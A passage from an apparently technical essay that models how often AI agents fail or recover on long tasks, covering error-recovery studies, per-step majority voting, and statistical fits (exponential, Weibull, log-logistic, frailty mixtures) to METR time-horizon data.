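If a run passes only when it ends with no unrepaired errors, the success curve is steeper near the start. The pass rate falls by 3% at the first step, by 0.7% at the tenth, and by 0.55% per step later on. Someone who read this as a survival curve would conclude that the hazard rate falls during a task, although the agent's error and recovery rates never change. The early drop occurs because an agent has no time to repair an error made in the last few steps, and those steps are a larger part of a short task. The effect would be smaller for an agent that keeps working until it has checked its result.

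Repairs also make runs longer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. In the three-state model, if contaminated steps make no progress, 100 steps of useful work take about 112 steps with r = 0.2. This overhead grows in proportion to task length, so the curve is still exponential in human time.

### How often agents recover

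The largest set of evidence comes from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. The paper collected 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, terminal use, and biological data analysis, and released the annotations as the TRAVERSE benchmark. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. A decision counted as a mistake only if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time and led the agent away from a solution.

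After a first mistake, agents went on to solve the task in 30.5% of runs. The rate was 72% in software engineering and 19% in computer use, even though agents in software engineering were worse at noticing their mistakes and overlooked 76% of them when reasoning. The researchers attribute the higher recovery rate to feedback from the environment, because tests can expose an error and confirm a fix. In computer use, agents usually noticed that something was wrong but had less help checking whether a fix had worked. Without a visible error message, agents caught their first mistake only about one time in seven.

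This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, since the tasks and the mix of models also differ. The 30.5% also isn't a direct estimate of how often agents repair an error, because a run can pass with an unrepaired mistake that the final test doesn't cover, or an agent can fix its first mistake and then fail because of a later one. About 43% of the failed runs had no single decisive mistake, so the calculation excludes them.

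Accuracy on the next step is a poor measure of recovery from an error. In computer use, agents got the next step right 42% of the time after a wrong one, but they solved only 19% of tasks after a first mistake. An agent that has deleted a file, for example, can choose a sensible next command without restoring the file. In 84% of the failed runs in software engineering and computer use, the last step looked correct on its own.

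*When to Intervene?* (2026) counts recovery from each error rather than whether a run succeeds after its first error. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop tasks, agents recovered from 659 of 1,202 errors, or 55%. On web tasks they recovered from 66 of 201, or 33%. Recovery rates for whole runs can be much lower. If each error had an independent 55% chance of repair, an agent that made three errors would repair all of them 16% of the time.

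Recovery times don't fit a constant recovery rate. The median was two steps on OSWorld and three on web tasks, but the longest recoveries took 78 and 48 steps. If r and b were constant and half of all recoveries took at most two steps, the chance of a given recovery taking 78 steps would be less than one in a billion. Agents seem to fix some errors almost immediately and have much more trouble with others. A more realistic model would need at least two contaminated states, one for errors that are easy to fix and one for those that are hard. With fixed rates in each state, its survival curve would still become exponential on long tasks.

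*ReflectPO* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3-8B, did much worse on tests of tool use over several turns, recovering from 19% of its wrong steps. It corrected every error in 14% of the runs that contained errors. If each of these runs had two errors and the model repaired them independently, it would have corrected both in under 4% of them. So either many of these runs contained only one error, or the repairs were concentrated in certain runs. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, identified the errors and recoveries, and it may have misjudged some of them.

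*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined why repairs fail by using Claude to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven runs. An agent or a checking tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error.

These figures can't be used to estimate the recovery rate, because a sample of failed runs leaves out the runs that agents rescued. Even in this sample, agents repaired some other errors. In 11 runs, the human annotators of the original data blamed an earlier step than Claude did, and in most of these runs the agents corrected that earlier mistake before failing because of another.

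The typical failed repair was a new plan that changed the next action but kept the belief behind the mistake. For example, an orchestrating agent would notice a loop and order a different action, and the loop would return in another form. The annotations suggest that going back to a saved state would have been enough in 35 runs, but that in 56 others the agent would have repeated the fault because it lay in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule. The researchers didn't rerun the agents to check these judgments.

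One remedy is to let the agent remember why it went back. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's context and environment together, then lets the agent return to an earlier point with information from its previous attempts. The researchers report higher success rates than the comparison methods across several models and kinds of task.

Recovery is easier when an error is obvious and the agent can easily try again. In the survival world of *ASIWorld*, every agent that ran out of food eventually found something to eat. But an agent that keeps trying can appear to recover even when it learns slowly. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro had 468 siting commands rejected because the building sites were invalid, and only seven accepted.

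Outside a game, retrying can cause damage. An agent that loses the confirmation of a payment may send the payment twice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites tests from a benchmark called UndoBench in which simply retrying after a lost confirmation repeated the external action in 53% of trials. Trying to repair an error can therefore make permanent failure more likely, which the three-state model would represent as a higher b.

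### Voting at every step

A system can also try to stop errors before they affect the task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes MAKER, which samples a language model several times for each step and uses the answer that wins a vote. It solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a wrong move.

MAKER used GPT-4.1-mini, a relatively small OpenAI model that doesn't write out long reasoning before it answers. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to give the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then made that move and started a new vote.

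Suppose each vote is independently correct with probability p, all wrong votes give the same wrong answer, and voting stops when one answer is v votes ahead. The chance that the wrong answer wins then follows from the gambler's ruin problem, in which two players bet until one runs out of money.

Take any sequence of votes in which the correct answer wins. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + v correct ones, and its probability is

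p^(w+v) (1-p)^w

Swapping every correct vote for a wrong one, and the reverse, gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. Its probability is

p^w (1-p)^(w+v)

The first probability is (p/(1-p))^v times the second, whatever the value of w. The same ratio must hold for the total chances of a correct and a wrong result. Since one answer eventually wins, the error rate per step is

e = 1 / (1 + (p/(1-p))^v)

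With p = 0.99, the correct answer has odds of 99 to 1 on a single vote. Each additional vote of margin multiplies those odds by 99.

| Margin v | Error rate per step | Half-life | Success over a million steps | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 69 steps | practically 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 6,800 steps | practically 0 | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 670,000 steps | 36% | 3.06 |
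| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 67 million steps | 99% | 4.08 |

Voting changes the half-life but leaves the survival curve exponential in the number of steps, because a wrong answer that wins a vote remains in the solution. A task 99 times as long needs a margin only one vote larger, so the total number of votes grows only slightly faster than the number of steps. The votes for one step can also run in parallel, which limits the delay.

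This answers part of LeCun's argument that long answers are bound to fail. In the Towers of Hanoi, the model's own error rate didn't have to reach zero for a million steps to succeed. GPT-4.1-mini made about one error per 1,000 ordinary answers, and at that rate a margin of three gives a 99.9% chance of solving the whole puzzle.

The calculation depends heavily on the correct answer being the most likely one at every step. Suppose a model is almost perfect on a million steps but has one step where it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With a margin of three, the wrong answer wins that vote 77% of the time, so the whole task succeeds at most 23% of the time. Raising the margin to four makes the wrong answer win 84% of the time. One such step in a million barely changes the average accuracy, so the average would not reveal the problem.

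MAKER found a milder form of this problem. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on no more than one or two steps in the run. This happened on considerably more steps when the system accepted very long answers and tried to repair badly formatted ones. Discarding those answers reduced the number, but one step still needed 18 rounds of voting.

The puzzle was also unusually well suited to voting. The researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into moves in advance, and the current position contained nearly everything the model needed. Correct answers were always identical, so a program could count them. In software engineering, two correct fixes may look quite different, and an agent has to work out the steps itself.

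Voting on larger pieces of work quickly increases the computation needed, because the model has to get a whole piece right to cast a correct vote. Suppose a task has a million steps, the model gets each step right 99% of the time, and the goal is a 90% chance of success. Under the paper's formula, voting on blocks of 1,000 steps would take more than 11,000 times as much computation as voting on single steps.

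The same difficulty applies to running the whole task several times and choosing the best result. If each run has a 1% chance of success, it takes 69 independent runs to have an even chance that at least one succeeds, and someone still has to recognise the successful one. Choosing among runs can work well for tasks that agents already complete fairly often. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* trained a small model, Scout, to judge complete runs. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal, choosing the run Scout rated highest out of five raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, choosing from about three runs raised it from 75.6% to 78.0%.

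Adding checkers helps little unless they miss different errors. If one checker misses 20% of errors and a second independently misses 20%, only 4% get past both. But if the second misses 80% of the errors that got past the first, 16% get past both. Two copies of the same model reading the same evidence are probably closer to the second case. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* therefore recommends checkers that read evidence the working agent didn't use, and judges that such a checker could have spotted the error in 74% of the failed runs the paper examined.

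## Fitting survival curves to agent results

In 2025, Ord compared exponential curves with METR's log-logistic ones by eye, without a formal test. The exponential looked better for some of the six agents and worse for others. He preferred the exponential mainly because it is the simplest survival curve.

The two curves are hard to tell apart by eye because both look like an S on METR's charts, which show human time on a logarithmic scale. They differ mainly in steepness. At the 50% point, the rate at which success falls with the logarithm of t is β/4 for a log-logistic curve and (κ ln 2)/2 for a Weibull curve. The two are equally steep there when

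β = 2κ ln 2 ≈ 1.39κ

An exponential curve is a Weibull curve with κ = 1, so near its midpoint it resembles a log-logistic curve with a slope of 1.39, whatever its half-life.

Comparing the 50% and 80% horizons gives a rough check on the curve's steepness. Under a constant hazard rate, the 50% horizon is 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon. Ord could reasonably attribute Claude 3.7 Sonnet's larger ratio to noise, but Kwa and colleagues found ratios of four to six across their models. Those ratios correspond to a β between 0.77 and 1, or a κ between 0.63 and 0.82, so the fitted curves are all shallower than an exponential.

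A mistake in METR's software probably accounts for a little of this. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the fitting procedure penalised steep slopes until March 2026, which made every curve slightly too shallow and generally lowered the 80% horizons.

### Hamilton's Weibull curves and Ord's revision

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton carried out a more formal analysis (Hamilton, 2026). He doubted that hazard rates are ever constant. The human risk of death, for example, is higher in infancy than in the years that follow, and rises again in old age. He therefore fitted Weibull curves to METR's results for each model and compared them with log-logistic curves.

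The fitted κ was below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for the people METR had timed. A κ of 0.9 is close to a constant hazard rate. On a task twice as long as its 50% horizon, an agent succeeds 25% of the time if survival is exponential (κ = 1), 27% if κ is 0.9, and 35% if κ is 0.6.

More capable models had lower hazard rates overall, but Hamilton found no relationship between a model's size and its κ. As models improved, the success curve stretched towards longer tasks without noticeably changing shape.

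He compared the Weibull curve with METR's log-logistic curve using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Each curve scored better for seven models, and the log-logistic came out slightly ahead when he analysed all the models together.

Hamilton warned against drawing strong conclusions from the values of κ. Each fit estimates two correlated parameters from limited data, and the weaker models fail so early that their curves are poorly determined. Longer tasks in the suite also tend to be harder, so he described the horizontal axis as "task time/difficulty". He concluded that there was not enough evidence in the data to tell which curve was right.

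Ord accepted the analysis in February. He noted that a Weibull curve always fits at least as well as an exponential, because the exponential is a special case of it, so a better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him. He changed his mind because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. By then Hamilton had added newer data, and Ord described the models' κ values as clustered around 0.6.

The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks because they all attempted the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues warn that this makes the errors in the models' horizons highly correlated. Anything about the task suite that flattens one model's curve will tend to flatten the others. Even if κ is truly below 1 across tasks, the hazard rate may not fall within each task, since mixing easy and hard tasks also lowers κ.

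Hamilton's estimate of κ for Claude Opus 4.5 puzzled Ord. The model had an excellent 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% one, so he expected its κ to be unusually low, like the human value, but the estimate was similar to those for other agents. Ord suggested that the data for any single model may be too noisy.

METR's later tests support that suggestion. METR repeatedly left out a family of similar tasks, fitted various curves to the remaining results, and measured how well each curve predicted the omitted ones. Log-logistic curves with one slope shared by all models predicted them best. Estimating a separate slope for each model seems to add more noise than information. METR's horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a shared slope of about 0.84, which matches a Weibull curve with a κ of 0.6. METR didn't test an exponential curve.

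### Why the fitted curves may be too shallow

Agents sometimes fail very easy tasks, and a few such failures can change the whole fitted curve. A log-logistic curve predicts almost certain success on short tasks, so it has to become much shallower to fit them. To show this, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. The slope implied by these horizons rose from about 0.6 to more than 0.9, still below the 1.39 at which a log-logistic curve resembles an exponential.

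Errors in the recorded task lengths also flatten the curve. If a task recorded as eight hours takes only three, agents will do better on it than its recorded length suggests, and they will do worse on tasks that are longer than recorded. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. These random errors push κ down, whereas the fixed reading time in short tasks pushes it up.

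METR tried to correct for the errors by adding more noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to a suite with no noise. For Opus 4.6, the correction lowered the Weibull estimate of the 50% horizon by 39% and raised the 80% estimate by 9%. These changes raise κ from about 0.5 to 0.66.

METR published eight corrected pairs of horizons for Opus 4.6, using four kinds of curve on both the full suite and the private tasks alone. In every pair, the 50% horizon is 4.4 to 6.0 times as long as the 80% horizon, compared with about ten times in METR's standard fit. Timing errors may therefore explain much of the model's shallow curve, but all the corrected ratios are still above the 3.1 that an exponential gives. METR places little confidence in the exact numbers. When it added about as much noise as the data already contained, the 50% horizon sometimes didn't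 change and sometimes more than doubled.

The choice of tasks matters at least as much as the choice of curve. Excluding the public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because the model did very well on a few public machine learning problems. METR considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

A smooth curve with one or two parameters may also be the wrong shape for this suite. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's shared-slope version with two statistical models that let difficulty rise unevenly with human time. Both alternatives predicted held-out results better on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement was for AI models with 50% horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new horizon estimates were outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

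Difficulty is nearly flat for task lengths between 2 and 30 minutes, and a Weibull curve can't follow a decline that stops and then resumes. The κ of a curve fitted across this range is a compromise between the flat stretch and the steeper declines on either side, so it may not describe the hazard rate at any particular task length.

### Disagreement in the tails

Curves that are close together in the middle of the data can give very different horizons at high success rates. The table shows three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. The Weibull and log-logistic curves have typical fitted slopes and are almost equally steep at the midpoint.

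| Success rate | Exponential | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1 minute | 0.8 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds | 2 minutes 18 seconds |
| 80% | 3 hours 52 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes | 2 hours 7 minutes |
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 10% | 40 hours | 89 hours | 187 hours |

Each additional nine of reliability eventually divides the horizon by 10 under the exponential, 18 under this log-logistic curve and 46 under this Weibull curve. At 99% reliability, the Weibull curve allows about a quarter of the task length that the log-logistic does. Ord puts the difference at a factor of 20, but the slopes in the table don't produce one that large.

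In the middle of the range, between one hour and 30 hours, the success rates predicted by the Weibull and log-logistic curves differ by less than two and a half percentage points. The exponential curve predicts 18% success on 30-hour tasks, compared with 30% for the Weibull and 32% for the log-logistic. METR's suite has very few tasks that long.

Very short tasks could distinguish the curves, but the predicted failure rates are low. On one-minute tasks, this agent should fail 0.1% of the time under the exponential, 0.5% under the log-logistic and 1.3% under the Weibull. Even if everything else about the Weibull and log-logistic curves were known, an 80% chance of detecting the difference between them at the usual 5% significance level would require roughly 850 independent one-minute tasks, while METR's whole suite has 228 tasks.

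The tasks would also have to be nearly free of defects. If 1% of them were broken, an agent whose true curve was log-logistic would fail 1.5% of the time, slightly more often than the Weibull curve predicts. Hamilton estimates that more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks would be needed at success rates where both curves predict very rare failures. Repeating the same tasks many times wouldn't be an adequate substitute, because attempts at one task tend to have the same outcome.

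All three curves also assume that the failure rate approaches zero as tasks get shorter. One of METR's alternatives instead caps the success rate at 99.5%, however easy the task. That cap would cut the log-logistic 99% horizon in the table from about two minutes to about one, and the agent would have no 99.9% horizon.

Ord slightly favours the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, although the log-logistic curve fits slightly better. He also concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. The data support this conclusion better than they support a preference for either curve.

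Even 80% horizons depend heavily on the statistical model. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes on tasks picked at random. METR's estimate was 15 minutes. The horizon for random tasks is shorter because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate by more than unusually easy ones raise it.

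Moss argued that METR had overstated 80% horizons by about a factor of ten, believing that METR's method described tasks of average difficulty. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that its curves use results from every task at each length, so they are closer to the figure for random tasks. Moss then withdrew that description. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar statistical model and obtained 80% horizons about twice METR's for recent AI models. The statistician suspected that Moss's model gave low estimates because it counted errors in estimated task times as real differences in difficulty. Moss had acknowledged treating human times as known, which made the reported intervals too narrow.

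### The curve for people

People's success rates fall more slowly with task length than agents' do. In METR's data, people had a 50% success rate at about an hour and a half and were still above 20% at 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard rate would give 0.4%. Ord's 2025 paper gives 6.25% because he mistakenly halved the success rate each time the length doubled, instead of squaring it. The corrected figure makes the contrast with the observed rate much stronger. A Weibull curve with Hamilton's κ of 0.37 gives 22% at 12 hours.

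Hamilton inferred that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later. When he added newer models in February 2026, GPT-5 and Claude Opus had about the same overall hazard as people but still had a higher κ, which he took as a sign that people are better at correcting their errors. If so, training agents so that their hazard rate falls as a task goes on might matter more than lowering it by the same factor throughout.

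But a mixture of people with different levels of skill could produce the same curve without anyone correcting errors. Suppose 45% of people have a half-life of 10.5 hours on these tasks and the other 55% have one of 35 minutes. Each group has a constant hazard rate, but together they succeed on 50% of 1.5-hour tasks and 20% of 12-hour tasks. Ord raised this possibility himself. This is less of a problem for agents because METR fits a separate curve for each model, whereas the human curve combines many people.

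An 18-fold difference in half-life is large for professionals whom METR tried to match to suitable tasks. It may still be realistic when a task requires a specialised technique that some of them know and others have to learn.

METR's payment scheme is another possible explanation. Kwa and colleagues wanted as many successful timings as possible, so they paid contractors in a way that encouraged them to guess quickly or give up early and move on. They believe this made the measured human horizon of an hour and a half artificially low, since METR would pay people for up to eight hours on each task. If people abandoned some tasks of every length, they would fail more short tasks than they would from lack of ability alone. The curve would then start lower and fall more slowly, which lowers κ.

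METR's pass marks may also raise the human curve for long tasks. On the eight-hour research problems, the pass mark was the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Some of those people were bound to reach it, so if the human curve includes their attempts, its success rate at eight hours partly reflects how METR set the mark.

The difference between 0.37 and 0.6 is therefore poor evidence that people and agents fail in different ways. For a fairer comparison, researchers could pay people only for correct work, give each person enough tasks to fit an individual curve, and compare those curves with the curves for individual models.

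### What a good exponential fit would show

An exponential fits well on at least one other set of tasks. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, analysed 3,840 attempts by AI systems at 50 problems from Project Euler, a website where people solve mathematical problems by writing programs. They measured each problem's length as the geometric mean of the five fastest human solution times, counted from when the site published the problem.

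For each system, they sorted the problems by length into six groups and plotted the logarithm of the success rate against human time. If the hazard rate is constant, the points should fall on a straight line that starts at 100% success. Across the 22 systems with enough data, the median R² was 0.92, where 1 is a perfect fit. It was 0.994 for GPT-5.4, which had a half-life of about four hours, but 0.47 for GPT-5.1. When they did not fix the line's starting point, it started between 85% and 115% for 18 of the systems.

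This method somewhat favors the exponential. Holmes and Schmitt dropped any group of problems on which a system had no successes, because zero has no logarithm, and those are the groups where success fell furthest. Six points are also too few to rule out other shapes, and Holmes and Schmitt didn't test a Weibull curve.

The horizons from their separate log-logistic fits also look closer than METR's to what an exponential would give. The three strongest systems had 50% horizons of 2.6 to 4.3 hours and 80% horizons of 1 to 1.35 hours, so the 50% horizons were roughly two to four times as long. The shape of the success curve may therefore depend on the set of tasks as well as on the agents.

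Holmes and Schmitt don't regard the good fit as decisive evidence for a constant rate of fatal mistakes. Solving a Project Euler problem usually depends on finding one mathematical simplification, and after that there may be little left to get wrong. An exponential curve fit the results well even though these problems are poor examples of a long chain of similar steps.

The same curve can arise in several other ways. Longer tasks may have fewer but harder steps per hour, or agents may make many errors and repair most of them at a steady rate. The curve can even arise when an agent's failures involve no chance. Suppose an agent always handles some kinds of obstacle and never handles others, and the ones it can't handle occur independently at an average rate of one for every ten hours of human work. By the Poisson distribution, a share exp(-t/10) of tasks lasting t hours contain none of these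 obstacles, and the agent succeeds only on those tasks. Its success curve is therefore exactly exponential, with a half-life of 6.9 hours, but running it again on the same task would always give the same result.

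## Differences between tasks and the evidence from repeated runs

An agent can have a constant hazard rate within each task and still produce a success curve whose hazard rate falls. This happens when some tasks are riskier per minute than others of the same length.

Suppose that half the tasks at every length have a half-life of 10 minutes for some agent, and the other half have one of 100 minutes. The hazard rate is 6.9% per minute on the risky tasks and 0.69% on the safe ones, and neither rate ever changes. The success rate on tasks of t minutes is the average of two exponential curves:

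S(t) = ½ × 2^(-t/10) + ½ × 2^(-t/100)

The last column of the table gives the hazard rate that someone would calculate from this curve without knowing that there were two kinds of task.

| Human time | Success rate | Share of successes that are on risky tasks | Hazard rate of the curve, per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 100% | 50% | 3.8% |
| 10 minutes | 72% | 35% | 2.9% |
| 30 minutes | 47% | 13% | 1.5% |
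| 1 hour | 34% | 2% | 0.8% |
| 2 hours | 22% | 0.1% | 0.7% |

At the start, the curve's hazard rate is the plain average of the rates for risky and safe tasks. The agent fails seven-eighths of the risky half-hour tasks and fewer than a fifth of the safe ones, so most of its successes at that length are on safe tasks. Beyond an hour, the risky tasks contribute almost nothing, and the curve falls at almost the same rate as it would for safe tasks alone.

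This made-up agent would perform much like the real ones. Its 50% horizon is 26 minutes and its 80% horizon is 6.4 minutes, a ratio of just over four, which is about what METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It succeeds on 36% of 52-minute tasks, while the squaring rule predicts 25%. A Weibull curve through its success rates at 10 and 100 minutes has a κ of 0.62, and in 2026 Ord found that the fitted values clustered around 0.6.

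### Frailty

Demographers studied this problem in human mortality long before anyone measured AI agents. People differ in how likely they are to die at a given age, and the most vulnerable tend to die first, so the survivors are hardier on average even if no individual has become hardier. In *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979) gave each person a frailty, a lifelong fixed multiplier on their risk of death. They concluded that standard methods, which ignore these differences, underestimate how fast individuals age.

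The example of released prisoners in *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) is closer to the case of agents. The longer former prisoners have been out, the less likely they are to reoffend in the next month. This may be because there are two groups, "the reformed and the incorrigible", each with a constant risk of reoffending. The incorrigible soon reoffend and leave the sample, so the rate among the remainder falls even if no individual's risk changes.

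A short calculation shows that constant hazard rates always produce this pattern unless they are all equal. Let wᵢ be the share of survivors that belong to group i, whose constant hazard rate is λᵢ. The hazard rate of the whole population is the average m = Σ wᵢλᵢ. A group that is riskier than average shrinks as a share of the survivors, and a safer one grows, each at the rate wᵢ(m - λᵢ). The average therefore changes at the rate

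Σ λᵢwᵢ(m - λᵢ) = m² - Σ wᵢλᵢ²

The right-hand side is minus the variance of the hazard rates among the survivors. A variance is never negative, so the average falls unless all the survivors have the same hazard rate, in which case it stays level. In the example with two kinds of task, the variance at the start is about 0.001, so the curve's hazard rate drops by about a tenth of a percentage point in the first minute.

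*Attrition in heterogeneous cohorts* (Vaupel and Zhang, 2010) proves the general version, in which individual hazard rates can also change. The population's hazard rate changes by the average of the individual changes minus the variance of the individual rates. Individual risks can therefore rise while the population's risk falls. In the paper's example, half of a group of childless women are married and have first births at a rate of 0.5 a year, while the unmarried half have them at 0.1 a year. Both rates are rising by 0.02 a year. The variance is 0.04, so the group's rate is falling by 0.02 a year.

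Ord had worked on the same mathematics before he wrote about agents. The Lindy effect is the tendency of some things, such as books in print, to have longer futures ahead of them the longer they have already lasted. Many people had assumed that it requires a falling hazard rate. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, showed that a constant hazard rate of unknown size is enough. If the rate could equally well be anything from 0 to some maximum K, the chance of surviving to t is the average of exp(-kt) over that range:

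S(t) = (1 - exp(-Kt)) / (Kt)

Once Kt is large, this is nearly 1/(Kt), so doubling the length halves the chance of survival instead of squaring it. A radioactive atom of an unknown isotope behaves like this. Each second it lasts is evidence that its half-life is long, although the atom itself has not changed.

The same thing happens when the individual hazard rates rise as a power of time. If each rate grows in proportion to t and only the constant of proportionality is unknown, then by Ord's formula the chance of survival eventually shrinks as 1/t², and the hazard rate of the curve eventually falls as 2/t. Ord found that the effect disappears if the individual hazard rates grow exponentially, as human mortality does in old age. It also fades if the possible rates have a minimum above zero, which is why the curve in the table becomes an ordinary exponential after the first hour or so.

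In a 2025 footnote about easier and harder tasks, Ord applied this to agents. The footnote predicts a κ below 1 for every model, which is the result that changed his mind the following year.

If the hazard rate falls only because some tasks are safer than others, replacing an agent partway through a task does not reduce the chance of success. A run that has survived an hour is probably on one of the safer tasks, and a fresh agent would be just as likely to complete the remaining work.

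### Why the success curve cannot settle it

METR's own formula can arise entirely from constant hazard rates. Suppose the hazard rate λ varies across tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. Averaging the exponential survival curves over that distribution gives

S(t) = ∫₀^∞ h exp(-hλ) exp(-λt) dλ = h / (h + t) = 1 / (1 + t/h)

This is a log-logistic curve with a slope of exactly 1 and a 50% horizon of h. If h is an hour, half the tasks have a half-life above an hour, a tenth below 18 minutes, and a tenth above six and a half hours. A spread of that size is plausible, since o1 nearly always solved one issue from METR's own code and no model solved another of about the same length.

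Ruiqi Zhao, of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, extends this result in the November 2026 preprint that proposed the nested prefixes. Zhao is the only author, and there is no sign yet of peer review. According to a note in the preprint, AI assistants, mainly Claude, did much of the mathematical derivation, wrote the code and drafted the text, and Zhao checked the proofs and results. The main mathematical results are short and follow from classical theorems, so a reader can verify them. The data analysis is harder to check independently, though the code is public.

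Every log-logistic curve with a slope β of 1 or less is a mixture of constant hazard rates. At a slope of 1, the rates follow an exponential distribution, and lower slopes require a wider spread. Such a mixture cannot produce a slope above 1, because the hazard rate of the log-logistic curve then rises at first, while that of a mixture of constant rates never rises. The slope is 1 or less exactly when the 50% horizon is at least four times the 80% horizon, and the ratios of four to six that Kwa and colleagues reported all meet that condition.

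The second result allows the hazard rate to change within tasks. Each task has a frailty Z, which multiplies its risk, and all tasks share a within-task shape k. The chance of success on a task of length t is then

exp(-Z (t/s)^k)

where s sets the scale. A k above 1 means that the hazard rate rises during a task, and a k below 1 means that it falls. Zhao shows that a log-logistic success curve with slope β can come from any k that is at least β, given a suitable distribution of frailty, and from no smaller k.

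If the success curve has a slope of 0.8, tasks have to become 243 times as long for the success rate to fall from 90% to 10%. For the same fall, a single task would need to become only about five times as long if k is 2, 22 times if k is 1, and 47 times if k is 0.8. The individual curves are steeper than the success curve in each case, but they drop at different lengths on different tasks, so averaging them produces a gradual decline. Individual curves of different shapes can therefore give the same success curve, but the steeper they are, the more the tasks have to differ.

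k can't be smaller than β, because averaging over tasks can't make the curve steeper. On very short tasks, METR's formula gives a failure rate of about (t/h)^β, while a task with frailty Z fails at a rate of about Z(t/s)^k. If k were smaller than β, (t/s)^k would be far larger than (t/h)^β for short enough tasks. The average could then match METR's formula only if nearly every task had a frailty of zero, which would mean the agent never failed.

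The same limit applies to Weibull curves, with κ in place of β. Hamilton's fitted values of around 0.6 therefore show only that k is at least about 0.6, so the hazard rate within tasks could be falling, constant or rising. To demonstrate this, Zhao simulated an agent with a constant hazard rate on every task and fitted a Weibull curve to its results, which gave a κ of 0.53.

More tasks would measure the curve better but wouldn't resolve this. Any k above β requires a frailty distribution with an infinite average, so a noticeable share of tasks must be extremely risky for the agent. This doesn't rule out such a k, because a task with an enormous frailty is just one that the agent almost always fails, and METR's suite has many of those for most agents.

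Zhao credits Pranay Mahendrakar and Ranadhir Ghosh with making the general point less formally. In the October 2026 preprint *Three hazards under one horizon*, Mahendrakar argues that the constant-hazard, step-by-step and log-logistic accounts describe different levels of the same data. According to the subtitle, the trend in 50% horizons hardly depends on which account is right, but every forecast at high reliability does. Ghosh writes in the documentation for a software package that repeated runs can solve the problem but a better-fitting curve can't.

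### Running the same task twice

METR's agents attempted most tasks several times, and the repeated runs contain information that is lost in the success curve. If tasks of the same length differ a lot, two runs of one task will tend to have the same outcome, but if the tasks are all alike, the outcome of one run won't help to predict the other.

The agent with two kinds of task succeeds half the time on 26-minute tasks, with a success rate of 16% on the risky ones and 84% on the safe ones. Two independent runs of the same task therefore both succeed 36% of the time on average. If an agent has the same 50% horizon but its tasks are all alike and its hazard rate actually falls during each task, two runs of a 26-minute task both succeed 25% of the time. Repeated runs can therefore distinguish the two agents even when their success curves look very similar.

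The 36% is also the first agent's success rate on tasks twice as long, because when the hazard rate is constant, two runs of one task accumulate the same total hazard as a single run of a task twice as long. This holds for both the risky tasks and the safe ones, so it also holds for the average.

The rule for other shapes follows in one line. On a task with success rate p, two independent runs both succeed with probability p². In Zhao's model that is

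exp(-2Z (t/s)^k) = exp(-Z (2^(1/k) t/s)^k)

The chance that two runs of a task both succeed therefore equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. A task with double the total hazard is less than twice as long if the hazard rate rises during the task, and more than twice as long if it falls. On a chart with the base-2 logarithm of human time on the horizontal axis, the curve for two successes is the ordinary success curve shifted horizontally by 1/k, which is exactly one unit when the hazard rate is constant.

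For a log-logistic success curve with a slope of 0.8, the chance that two runs of a task at the 50% horizon both succeed is 1/(1 + 2^(0.8/k)). The table gives this chance for three values of k that all produce this same curve.

| Within-task shape | Equivalent lengthening of the task | Both runs succeed | Both runs have the same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling hazard, k = 0.8 | 2.4 times | 33% | 67% |
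| Constant hazard, k = 1 | 2 times | 36% | 73% |
| Rising hazard, k = 2 | 1.4 times | 43% | 86% |

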